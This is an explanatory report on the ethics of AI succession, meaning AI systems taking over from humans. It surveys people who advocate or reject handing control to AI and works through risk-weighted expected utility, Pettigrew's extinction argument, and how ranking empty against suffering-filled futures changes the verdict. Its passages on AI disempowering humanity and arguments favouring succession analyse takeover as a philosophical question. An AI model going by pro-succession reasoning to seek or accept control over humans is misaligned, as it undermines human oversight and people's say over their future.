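# How the ranking of empty, suffering-filled and modest futures decides the case for or against AI succession under risk-averse rules

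## The choice between human control and AI succession, and the rule used to judge it

AI succession means that AI systems take over from humans as the beings that shape, and perhaps populate, the long-run future. The alternative is continued human control, in which humans keep deciding the course of the future, however much they use AI. Many people find the idea of succession appalling, but some in and around the AI industry now argue that it would be good, because AI systems could live better lives than humans do, and in far greater numbers.

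Neither side knows how its preferred course would turn out, so comparing them requires a view of how good the possible futures are and a rule for choosing between gambles. The standard rule, expected utility, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Under rank-dependent rules, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its place in the order from worst to best. Risk-averse versions give worse outcomes extra weight. Philosophers have applied a rule of this kind to human extinction. Their published work does not cover AI succession, though the choice has a similar structure. Because the rule uses the order of outcomes, its verdict can depend on whether the worst future is one full of suffering or one with nobody in it, and on whether an empty world is worse than a mediocre one.

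### What succession means, and who wants it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humans could keep that ability even if AI systems drove the cars and designed the drugs. They could also lose it without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone might be enough. Loss of control therefore differs from succession, which requires an AI system to gain control.

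AI succession does not require human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects humanity to live on, permanently disempowered, under a (hopefully benevolent) AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. The more radical version considers succession worthwhile even if humans go extinct. People also disagree about who counts as a successor. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want newly built AI systems to displace humanity from people who want humans to merge with machines or upload their minds, and argues that the biological species would die out either way. Uploaded humans are a borderline case, but how they are classified hardly matters for the arithmetic below, which sorts futures by how well the lives in them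 go.

The best-known defender of succession is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no single body runs the world on a unified view, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will in time gain resources and power. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton grants that it could go well or badly, though he asks people to think positively about it. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that future AIs are literally our descendants in the sense of general Darwinian theory, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants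 even when they differ from them. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", which Sigal Samuel described for Vox in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and that about one in twenty welcome it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. Both figures are Critch's own estimates, and the guest commentary that cites them is hostile to both groups.

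The company leaders who have spoken on the record mostly oppose the idea. In November 2026 Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this account, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company wants to build tools, "not entities to replace" people, though The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts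 this with his older writing in favour of merging with machines. Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). Many readers took this as a wish to replace humanity, according to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Two months later Musk said that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

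### Four kinds of future

Four kinds of future are enough to state the problem.

A flourishing future is vast and full of very good lives, human or artificial, and it is what welfare-minded supporters of succession hope for. A modest future has positive value, but far less than the best attainable. For example, humanity might survive with lives that are mostly worth living, but never become very large or very happy. An empty world contains no beings whose lives go well or badly for them. It may be a dead planet, or it may be full of factories and data centres that spread from star to star under the direction of AI systems with no experiences or interests of their own. A suffering-filled world contains suffering on an astronomical scale, and most views count it as worse than nothing.

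Either option could in principle lead to any of the four futures. Humans might die out while fully in charge, and AI successors might live wonderful lives or no lives at all.

Sorting futures in this way assumes a view about what matters. AI Frontiers distinguishes utilitarian supporters of succession, who want as much wellbeing as possible, from "accelerationists", who want more intelligence, complexity and use of energy. An accelerationist might welcome a galaxy of brilliant machines that feel nothing, which a utilitarian would consider a failure. The calculations here concern people who judge a future by the lives in it. For them, the case for succession depends on AI systems having wellbeing. AI Frontiers notes that experts now take this possibility seriously but concedes that nobody has conclusive proof.

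### Expected utility and the birdwatcher

Deciding what to do when results are uncertain requires a decision theory as well as a ranking of futures. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that consequentialism, the family of moral views on which the best acts are those with the best results, supplies the ends of moral action but not a way to choose the means under uncertainty. Most consequentialists use expected utility for this without much argument, and Pettigrew thinks they should justify that choice.

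His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves for a birthday trip. At Shapwick Heath, she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss, she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Sheila cares only about pleasure, and every new species gives her the same amount, whether it is her first or her two-hundredth, so each can count as one unit of utility. Leighton Moss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, compared with 49 for Shapwick Heath, so under expected utility theory she should go to Leighton Moss.

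Yet it seems sensible to take the 49. Economists usually explain such caution by diminishing returns. A second million pounds improves a life less than the first, so a gamble on money is worth less to a person than its average payout. That can't explain Sheila's caution, because her hundredth bird is worth exactly as much to her as her first. If her caution is reasonable, it must come from her attitude to the gamble itself.

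Many people who think about the far future are in the same position as Sheila. On the total utilitarian view, the next billion happy lives add as much value as the last billion did, so someone who holds that view cannot appeal to diminishing returns to explain why they hesitate to gamble the whole future on a chance of paradise.

### Risk-weighted expected utility, step by step

The economist John Quiggin published the first rank-dependent theory of this kind in 1982 as "anticipated utility", largely to describe how people actually behave. In 2013, the philosopher Lara Buchak gave the main defence of the idea as an account of rational choice, in a version called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). An agent in Buchak's theory has probabilities, utilities and a risk function r, which takes the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome and returns the weight the agent gives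 to that probability.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the calculation in what is perhaps its clearest form. List the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst one, which the agent will get at the very least. Then take the improvement from the worst outcome to the second worst, multiply it by r of the probability of doing at least as well as the second worst, and add the result. Do the same for the improvement from the second worst to the third worst, and carry on up to the top. With utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, this comes to

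REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never give a higher probability a lower weight. A convenient family is r(p) = p^k, where the exponent k measures steepness. At k = 1, r(p) = p and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A higher k means more aversion to risk.

The REU of going to Leighton Moss is r(0.5) × 100, because the worst outcome there is 0 and Sheila has a probability of one half of improving on it by 100. Shapwick Heath has a certain value of 49. She should therefore choose Shapwick Heath whenever r(0.5) is below 0.49, which Pettigrew notes is the case for any k above 1.03. At k = 2, going to Leighton Moss is worth only as much as seeing 25 birds for certain.

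The function p² is cautious because it is convex. Its graph starts out flat and gets steeper, so it lies below the straight line r(p) = p between 0 and 1. Every improvement over the worst outcome therefore gets a weight smaller than its probability, and improbable improvements lose the most proportionally. A 90% chance gets a weight of 0.81, which is a tenth less than its probability. A 60% chance gets 0.36, and a 10% chance gets 0.01, only a tenth of its probability. This caution doesn't depend on the utilities, which can stay linear, as Sheila's are.

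Pettigrew builds the same theory from weights on outcomes. An outcome's weight is r applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the probability of doing better. If r is convex, the worst outcomes get more weight than their probability and the best get less.

The classic evidence for taking risk-averse rules seriously is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People are first offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They are then offered a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People tend to take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

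Expected utility cannot justify both choices, whatever utilities we assign to the sums of money. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1, and $5 million has utility 1 + x. The first preference requires 1 > 0.99 + 0.1x, so x must be below 0.1. The second requires 0.1 × (1 + x) > 0.11, so x must be above 0.1. With r(p) = p², the first condition becomes 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01x and the second becomes 0.01 × (1 + x) > 0.0121. Any x between 0.21 and 1.99 satisfies both.

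This does not settle the matter in REU's favour. As Mogensen mentions, some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are described incompletely, because someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing will also feel regret, which affects the utility of that outcome. If they are right, the ordinary choices are consistent with expected utility. But if defenders of a theory can redescribe outcomes freely, they can make it fit almost any choice. The reply also seems less natural for a choice among whole futures, some of which contain nobody to feel regret.

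### The running example

The numbers in the following example were invented for this report, only to show the mechanism. They are not estimates.

| Future | Value | Probability under continued human control | Probability under AI succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled | −100 | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Modest | 40 | 80% | 0% |
| Flourishing | 100 | 10% | 60% |

Human control is the steadier option here because it most likely leads to a modest future, with equally small chances of disaster and of the best outcome. Succession leads either to vast numbers of successors living very good lives or to an empty world, where there is nobody whose life goes well or badly. The empty world is therefore valued at zero, though one can dispute this. The suffering-filled world has a value but no probability yet, so the empty world ranks as the worst outcome that either option could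 bring about.

Human control is more likely to lead to a future that is at least modest (90% against 60%), but succession is more likely to lead to a flourishing one (60% against 10%). If one option had been at least as likely to reach both levels and more likely to reach one of them, it would have stochastically dominated the other, and every strictly increasing risk function would have favoured it. Neither option dominates, so the choice can depend on the attitude to risk.

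Under expected utility (k = 1), the calculation for human control starts at 0, adds 0.9 × 40 = 36 for the step up to a modest future, and adds 0.1 × 60 = 6 for the further step up to a flourishing one, for a total of 42. Succession has a single step, from 0 to 100, with probability 0.6, so its total is 60, which is 18 higher.

At k = 2 the steps stay as they are and the probabilities are squares:

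Human control: 0 + 0.9² × 40 + 0.1² × 60 = 32.4 + 0.6 = 33

AI succession: 0 + 0.6² × 100 = 36

Succession still wins, but only by 3 points, because it has lost 24 points of value while human control has lost 9. The reason for the larger loss is easier to see if we split succession's single step at the modest level, so that both options have the same steps.

| Improvement | Size | Chance under human control | Chance under succession | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 2 |
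|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty to modest | 40 | 90% | 60% | Human control by 12 | Human control by 18 |
| Modest to flourishing | 60 | 10% | 60% | Succession by 30 | Succession by 21 |

Human control probably avoids the empty world, and this advantage grows by half when k goes from 1 to 2. Succession offers a chance of a better than modest future, and this advantage shrinks by nearly a third. The value and probability of each future stay the same.

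An agent with k = 2 values the gamble on succession exactly as much as a guaranteed future worth 36. This agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed modest future, worth 40, to succession, while an agent who maximises expected utility would still take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 60. In the example, however, human control carries a one-in-ten chance of an empty world, which is enough for the k = 2 agent to rank it slightly below succession.

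Under human control, the empty world and the flourishing future each have a probability of 10%. At k = 2, the rule gives the empty world a weight of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the flourishing future a weight of 0.01. The empty world gets nineteen times as much weight only because it ranks worst and the flourishing future ranks best.

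## The published precedent, in which risk aversion favours extinction over survival

The published argument closest to the succession question is about human extinction. Pettigrew (2022) first made it in January of that year, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, and revised it that August. The Monist published the final version in 2024. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity (and perhaps for sentient life generally) and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility that, because the future could be so vast, even a tiny increase in the chance of a good one is worth an enormous amount.

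Pettigrew accepts the longtermist account of what makes a future good and changes only the decision rule. Under a moderately risk-averse rule, the same values and probabilities favour hastening human extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice, and says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw.

### The model

A donor with a large sum to give has three options. The donor can keep the money, which preserves the status quo. They can give it to the Happy Future Fund, a fictional charity that tries to prevent extinction and make future lives happier. Or they can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, also fictional, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

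Pettigrew measures value in utiles, where one utile is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, which comes to 10^19 utiles. The long miserable future has the same length and population, but nearly everyone in it suffers without relief, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. He assumes the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so this future is worth −10^19 utiles.

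A catch-all mediocre future lies between these extremes and might be long and mixed or shorter and happier. It is assigned 10^11 utiles, as much as a decade in which the present population lives at the top level. If humanity dies out within a century, its remaining time adds only 10^4 utiles. So the model has a flourishing future, a suffering-filled one, a modest one and a nearly empty one.

For the status quo, he puts the probability of extinction at 1%, which he considers conservative. He makes the long happy future a thousand times less likely than extinction, and the long miserable future a hundred times less likely than the happy one. He grants this gap between happiness and misery because many longtermists assume it, on the grounds that average human wellbeing has risen so much over the past thousand years.

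| Future | Value (utiles) | Probability under the status quo | Contribution at k = 1 (billion utiles) | Contribution at k = 1.5 (billion utiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^−5 | 100,000 | 316 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 10^−2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^−7 | −1,000 | −1,500 |
| Total | | | 99,099 | −1,085 |

The values and probabilities are Pettigrew's. The last two columns, which are not in his paper, show each value multiplied by the weight the rule gives it.

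A donation to the Happy Future Fund makes extinction slightly less likely, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation makes it more likely by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their original values. Pettigrew describes the change as one in ten thousand in the text of his August 2022 draft, but his table uses 10^−5 (one in a hundred thousand), which fits the rest of his arithmetic.

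Under expected utility, a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about one billion utiles. Using the same money to save a hundred small children from a fatal illness for certain would add about seven thousand years of life, at a lower level of wellbeing. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about one billion utiles. The Happy Future Fund is therefore the best option by far, and the Quiet End Foundation is the worst.

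A donor with k above 1.5 has exactly the reverse ranking. This level of risk aversion isn't extreme. At k = 1.5, Sheila the birdwatcher would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species as much as a guarantee of about 35, and an 80% chance as much as a guarantee of about 72. But when the same attitude is applied to the whole human future, the status quo gets a negative total, so this donor would rather have no future at all than the gamble we currently face.

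### Why the preference flips

The table shows most of the reason. When k rises from 1 to 1.5, the contribution of the long miserable future grows by 50%, while that of the long happy future shrinks by more than 99%.

The rule gives an unlikely worst outcome more weight than its probability, and an unlikely best outcome far less. If the worst outcome has probability s, its weight is 1 − (1 − s)^k. For small s this is almost exactly k × s, so a steeper risk function increases the weight only in proportion to k. If the best outcome has probability p, its weight is p^k. At k = 1.5, the happy future's probability of one in 100,000 becomes a weight of about one in 32 million.

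We can now see what a donation does. Pettigrew gives no formula for the point at which the preference flips, but a good approximation takes only a few steps. Suppose the Happy Future Fund raises the probabilities of both extreme futures by some small percentage. If p rises by 1%, p^k rises by about k%, so the gain from the happy future is proportional to k × p^k. The miserable future's weight is k × s, which rises by 1% along with s, so the loss is proportional to k × s. The two futures are equally large in value, one positive and one negative, and k appears on both sides and cancels. Preventing extinction is therefore worthwhile if p^k is greater than s, and the preference flips where

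p^k = s, or k = ln s / ln p

With p = 10^−5 and s = 10^−7, this gives k = 7/5 = 1.4. The calculation leaves out the mediocre future, which is worth only a hundred-millionth as much as the happy one but is almost certain to happen. Including it adds roughly 10^−8 to the left-hand side and moves the threshold to 1.41, a little below the 1.5 that Pettigrew uses.

The threshold is this low because the best future is so improbable in this model, so it doesn't show that risk-averse people should generally prefer extinction to survival. Suppose the happy future had a probability of 30% and the miserable one 1% (again, invented numbers). The threshold would rise to about 3.8, even though happiness would be only thirty times as likely as misery, compared with a hundred times in Pettigrew's model. At that level of risk aversion, Sheila would give up a 50% chance of 100 species for a guarantee of eight.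 The threshold rises because raising a probability to a power shrinks a 30% chance proportionally much less than a chance of one in 100,000.

### How well the result holds up

Pettigrew tests the result against several changes to the model. One adds value to the happy future that has no counterpart in the miserable one. Great art and science, for instance, might be good in themselves, apart from the pleasure they give, while their absence is neutral. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead as long as such goods don't multiply the value of the happy future by more than 2.5. At k = 1.6, it stays ahead even if they multiply that value by 8. The approximation above gives similar limits of about 2.9 and 9. At k = 2, it implies that the happy future would have to be about 900 times better for the Happy Future Fund to overtake. Such goods might therefore persuade a donor who is only slightly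 too cautious for the Happy Future Fund, but they are unlikely to persuade one with k = 2.

Pettigrew grants that the preference might reverse if the existence of human beings, or of moral agents generally, were good whatever their lives are like, because this would improve the miserable future as well as the happy one. He rejects that view because he thinks we value human existence for what people can do with it, and in the miserable future they never do those things. He replies similarly to appeals to people's strong preference that humanity should continue, and to our debts to earlier generations. He argues that most people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, and that our ancestors worked for the same thing.

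The result hardly depends on the probability of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord has put that probability at one in six and the forecasting site Metaculus had it at one in fifty in August 2022, but Pettigrew finds that for any k of at least 1.5 the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice whatever the probability. This is because the probability of extinction doesn't appear in the formula p^k = s. How far a donation can shift that probability also matters little, so the discrepancy between his text and his table is harmless.

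His result is less secure when the charities improve the future as well as lengthening or shortening it. He supposes that both charities spend part of the money this way, with a number n measuring the extent. The happy future becomes about twice as likely, and the miserable future falls to 1/n of its former probability. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice almost as soon as n exceeds 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation remains better until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still better at n = 9. Pettigrew acknowledges that the answer is very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion. He adds that, for a donor with k = 2, the future would become worth prolonging only after a dramatic shift towards improving it.

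None of his plots varies the value of the mediocre future, and this may be the weakest point of the model. The model values ten billion people living for a billion years, a fair number of them happy, at no more than one excellent decade. Suppose the mediocre future is worth a thousand excellent years instead, which is still only a millionth of the value of the long happy future. Because it is 99% likely, it now contributes about 9,850 billion utiles at k = 1.5, while misery subtracts 1,500 billion. The donor then prefers survival at any k up to about 200. The same thing happens if the mediocre future keeps its original value and the probability of misery is one in a billion rather than one in ten million. So the case for extinction requires both a cautious donor and a mediocre future worth almost nothing.

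### Counting artificial minds

The model values only human pleasure and pain. Pettigrew considers also counting animals, robots and minds in computer simulations, but he doubts that this would change much. It would add both to the pleasure in a long happy future and to the suffering in a long miserable one. Multiplying every value by the same factor does not change any comparison under risk-weighted expected utility.

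He then considers the case where the extra minds are AI systems that nobody has built yet. If humanity dies out this century, few of them will exist, so the value of extinction stays the same while the happy and mediocre futures become better and the miserable future becomes worse. This widens the gap in favour of the Quiet End Foundation. But if the new minds raise the stakes of all three surviving futures by the same factor, the value of k at which the preference flips barely moves, because p^k and s are both unaffected. A donor who already favoured extinction then has more at stake, but no other donors come to favour it.

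Artificial minds might also change the probabilities, and Pettigrew is less reassuring about this. Average human wellbeing has risen greatly over the past few centuries, but the wellbeing of livestock has fallen sharply while their numbers have soared. If people treat artificial minds as they treat farm animals, a long future could be miserable on balance even if humans do well. Raising the probability of misery tenfold for this reason, to one in a million, would lower the threshold from about 1.4 to about 1.2. This is at least as much a reason to take better care of artificial minds as a reason against having a future.

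### Other ways to avoid misery

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute Pettigrew's claim that donors should adopt a risk attitude based on those of everyone affected, a claim Mogensen doubts too. They also argue that even a donor who is very risk-averse, for whatever reason, has no good case for hastening extinction.

Such a donor wants above all to avoid the long miserable future, and could try to do so directly, by working against whatever might cause the misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. They point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to the mediocre and happy futures is better than shifting it to extinction.

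This follows from stochastic dominance. Moving a one-in-a-billion chance from the miserable future to either extinction or the mediocre future raises the probability of doing at least as well as extinction by one in a billion. Moving it to the mediocre future also raises the probability of doing at least as well as the mediocre future, so this option dominates the other.

The comparison assumes that both methods reduce the probability of a miserable future by the same amount. With Pettigrew's numbers, almost all the benefit comes from that reduction. At k = 1.5, moving that probability to the long happy future rather than to extinction adds only about 0.3% to the gain. A campaign for extinction could therefore still be the better choice if it reduced the probability of misery slightly more for the same money.

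It seems very unlikely to do so, at least in this model. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 10^−5 and lowers the probabilities of all other futures in proportion. The probability of misery was only 10^−7, so it falls by about 10^−12, or one part in 100,000. A charity that achieved the same reduction directly would do more good, because it wouldn't make happy or mediocre futures less likely. Pettigrew's donor has no such charity to give to, even in his check on improving the future, where both charities improve it equally and differ only in their effect on extinction.

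Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction without making misery more likely. People want children and sex, so humanity is unlikely to die out by choice. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail, because success would require everyone to comply and nobody to conceive by accident. That leaves methods such as burning fossil fuels to trigger a climate catastrophe, building weapons for a future war between great powers, or rushing towards dangerous AI. Any of these could leave survivors in a much worse world. They note that AI might disempower humanity without extinguishing it.

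In Pettigrew's model, an ordinary future has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being the long miserable one. If attempts to end humanity accidentally produced that future just once for every ten million times they succeeded, they would add about as much risk of misery as they removed. A deliberately started nuclear war or climate catastrophe seems unlikely to be that reliable. This objection seems the stronger of the two in practice, because it holds even if nobody can find a direct way to make the future better.

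Humanity may also have reasons to wait, since it could learn more about how its future is likely to go and might gain the power to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that a risk-averse rule can undermine these reasons. In their example, there is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they both become utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. At k = 2 neither gamble is worth taking, so humanity will end its own civilisation sooner or later. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there.

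Dying out at once has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, so the rule favours extinction, even though waiting seems obviously better because it may stop a gamble that the rule rejects. The chance of reaching the other planet halves the probabilities of both dystopia and utopia and puts an outcome worth 0 between them. The weight of dystopia falls by less than half, from 0.51 to about 0.28, but the weight of utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to give up risk-weighted expected utility. But someone who uses the rule cannot assume that keeping options open is worth the wait, whether the irreversible step is extinction or a transfer of power to AI.

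### From extinction to succession

In Pettigrew's model, extinction is the safe option. An empty world has almost no value, but nothing can go wrong in it. Succession is safe in this way only if the AI systems that take over neither have experiences nor create anything that has them. If they can have good or bad lives, succession is another gamble that may end in misery.

Risk aversion can therefore have opposite effects in the two cases. It favours extinction over a risky human future because extinction is nearly free of risk. In the running example, it favours human control because AI succession is the bigger gamble.

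If succession were certain to end in an empty world, it would be equivalent to extinction. In the running example it would be worth 0 at every k, compared with 33 for human control at k = 2. It could rank above human control only if human control carried enough risk of suffering to have a value below zero, as the status quo does in Pettigrew's model. Even then, the dominance argument would apply, because a better human future is preferable to an empty one for the same reduction in the probability of suffering. But the argument doesn't work against a succession that leads to flourishing, because a world of AI systems with wonderful lives may be better than anything humans would achieve by staying in charge.

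The worry about accidents applies more directly to AI succession. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that an attempt at extinction could lead to a long miserable future, and one way they list is that AI disempowers humanity without killing it. Succession could also take that form. Someone who favours succession because they fear what humans will do with the future therefore has to ask whether the handover itself could produce something worse.

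The threshold of 1.4 doesn't carry over to AI succession. It depends on a best future with a probability of one in 100,000, whereas enthusiasts for succession presumably think a flourishing future is a serious possibility. It also comes from a tiny change in the probabilities, which scales all the surviving futures up or down together. Succession would replace one whole gamble with another, so we have to compare their total values. In Pettigrew's model this makes little difference, because a donor choosing between the status quo and certain extinction would switch at a k of about 1.38 instead of 1.41. With a 30% chance of happiness, a 1% chance of misery and almost no value in between, the same donor would switch at about 2.9 instead of 3.8.

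## Whether the worst future is an empty world or one filled with suffering

In the running example, neither option could lead to a suffering-filled world, so the empty world ranked worst by default. Now suppose that one or both options have a 2% chance of leading to a suffering-filled world, and that each affected option's chance of leading to an empty world falls by 2 percentage points. The 2% is invented, like the other numbers in the example.

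| Which option carries the 2% chance | Human control at k = 2 | AI succession at k = 2 | Lead at k = 2 | Human control at k = 1 | AI succession at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 | 36 | Succession by 3 | 42 | 60 |
| Succession only | 33 | 32.04 | Human control by 0.96 | 42 | 58 |
| Human control only | 29.04 | 36 | Succession by 6.96 | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 29.04 | 32.04 | Succession by 3 | 40 | 58 |

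Expected utility favours succession in all four cases, by at least 16 points. At k = 2 the verdict changes in one case, where only succession can lead to the suffering-filled world.

The formula shows why. An option with a 2% chance of suffering now starts at −100 and has a 98% chance of doing at least as well as the empty world, so the step back up to zero is worth 0.98² × 100 = 96.04. That leaves the option 3.96 short. The steps above zero are the same as before, because the chances of a modest or a flourishing future have not changed. If s is the probability of suffering, the option loses

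100 × (1 − r(1 − s))

When s is the same for both options, both lose the same amount, so succession's lead stays at 3. This holds for any risk function and however bad the suffering is. When only succession carries the risk, its loss of 3.96 exceeds its lead of 3. Under expected utility, the loss is only 2 and the lead is 18. Risk aversion therefore hurts succession in two ways, by cutting its lead to a sixth and nearly doubling the loss from the 2% chance of suffering.

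An equal risk cancels out only when we compare the two options with each other. If the suffering-filled world were worth −1,000 and both options had a 2% chance of it, succession would come to −3.6 and human control to −6.6. Succession would still be ahead by 3, but the agent would prefer a guaranteed empty world to either. Pettigrew reaches his result about extinction in this way, since extinction carries no such risk.

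The distance between the two worst worlds matters as well as their order. If the suffering-filled world were worth −50 instead of −100, it would still rank last, but a 2% chance of it would lower succession's score by only 1.98, leaving succession ahead of human control by 34.02 to 33. Human control scores higher only if the suffering-filled world is worth less than about −76. An expected utility maximiser would choose human control only if that value were below −900, which would make the worst future more than nine times as bad as the best one is good.

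### Why suffering might be worse than nothing

Much of the early writing on superintelligent AI treated human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, objected that if a person can suffer fates worse than death, a civilisation can suffer fates worse than extinction. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom judged that incontinence, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that those patients were mostly imagining such conditions, but some people who live with terrible conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

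Classical utilitarianism reaches the same ranking by adding up pleasure and subtracting pain. An empty world scores zero, and a world of misery scores below zero. The theory is also symmetrical, so a future with 10^20 miserable lives is as bad as one with 10^20 happy lives is good. Pettigrew's model has this symmetry, and so do the values of −100 and 100 in the running example.

Many people think suffering should count for more than that. Some give priority to whoever is worst off, and others think helping existing people matters more than creating happy new ones. On an older view, found in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, happiness is just freedom from suffering, so creating more of it has no value of its own. The extreme form of this concern is negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes only by how much ill-being they contain, so no world can be better than an empty one. Mogensen (2023),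 in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that few philosophers now take this theory seriously. The best-known objection, from R. N. Smart in 1958, is that it would justify using a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. But Mogensen finds something compelling in the underlying idea that we must respond to suffering in a way we need not respond to a mere lack of pleasure, and he notes that several more respectable theories contain some version of it.

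Lexical views give some goods or evils absolute priority over others. On one such view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. In the formula, this amounts to letting the value of the suffering-filled world fall without limit. The option with the smaller chance of that world then wins at any k, including k = 1, so someone with this view doesn't need a theory of risk aversion to choose between human control and succession. The other futures matter only if the chances are exactly equal.

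Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, defends the ranking without relying on a general theory of value. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet and thinks it would be no disaster if it stayed lifeless. He also argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to terrible harm for a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but we shouldn't endanger pedestrians that way just to intensify someone's pleasure. A gamble on a vast and happy future looks more like speeding for pleasure. The people who would suffer if it failed have not agreed to it, and they would not have benefited if it had succeeded, because a miserable future and a happy one would contain different individuals.

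Knutsson's argument gives a reason to fear the suffering-filled world more than the empty one, but it doesn't in itself favour human control, because humans who stayed in charge would also bring huge numbers of beings into existence without their consent. It supports whichever option carries less risk of extreme suffering.

### Worlds that contain both

A future can contain astronomical suffering and still contain far more happiness. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of them lived in torment, there would be 10^19 victims, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian might accept this for the sake of the other lives, but someone who thinks torture can never be outweighed would call the future suffering-filled.

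Such disagreements can move the same future from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Suppose that 2 of the 60 percentage points that succession gives to flourishing are worlds of this mixed sort, and that the agent ranks them with the suffering-filled world at −100. At k = 2, succession falls from 36 to 29.68, below the 33 for human control. This lowers succession's value more than taking the 2 points from the empty world did, because the chance of flourishing falls too.

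Under the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that someone who accepts this need not rank a mixed world below an empty one, even though only the bad lives seem to count. Suppose a world has one person, and we add two people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. By the asymmetry, the original world is not better than this enlarged one. Now suppose one newcomer's welfare is −1 instead and the other's is 5. The gain seems to outweigh the loss, and if so, this third world is better than the second. If the original world were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, which the asymmetry denies. So adding a bad life and a good life together need not make the world worse.

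It need not make things better either. The natural way to keep the asymmetry consistent is to say that some worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as others. A rank-dependent rule cannot handle this because it has to rank every outcome. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has to decide where mixed worlds rank before using the rule.

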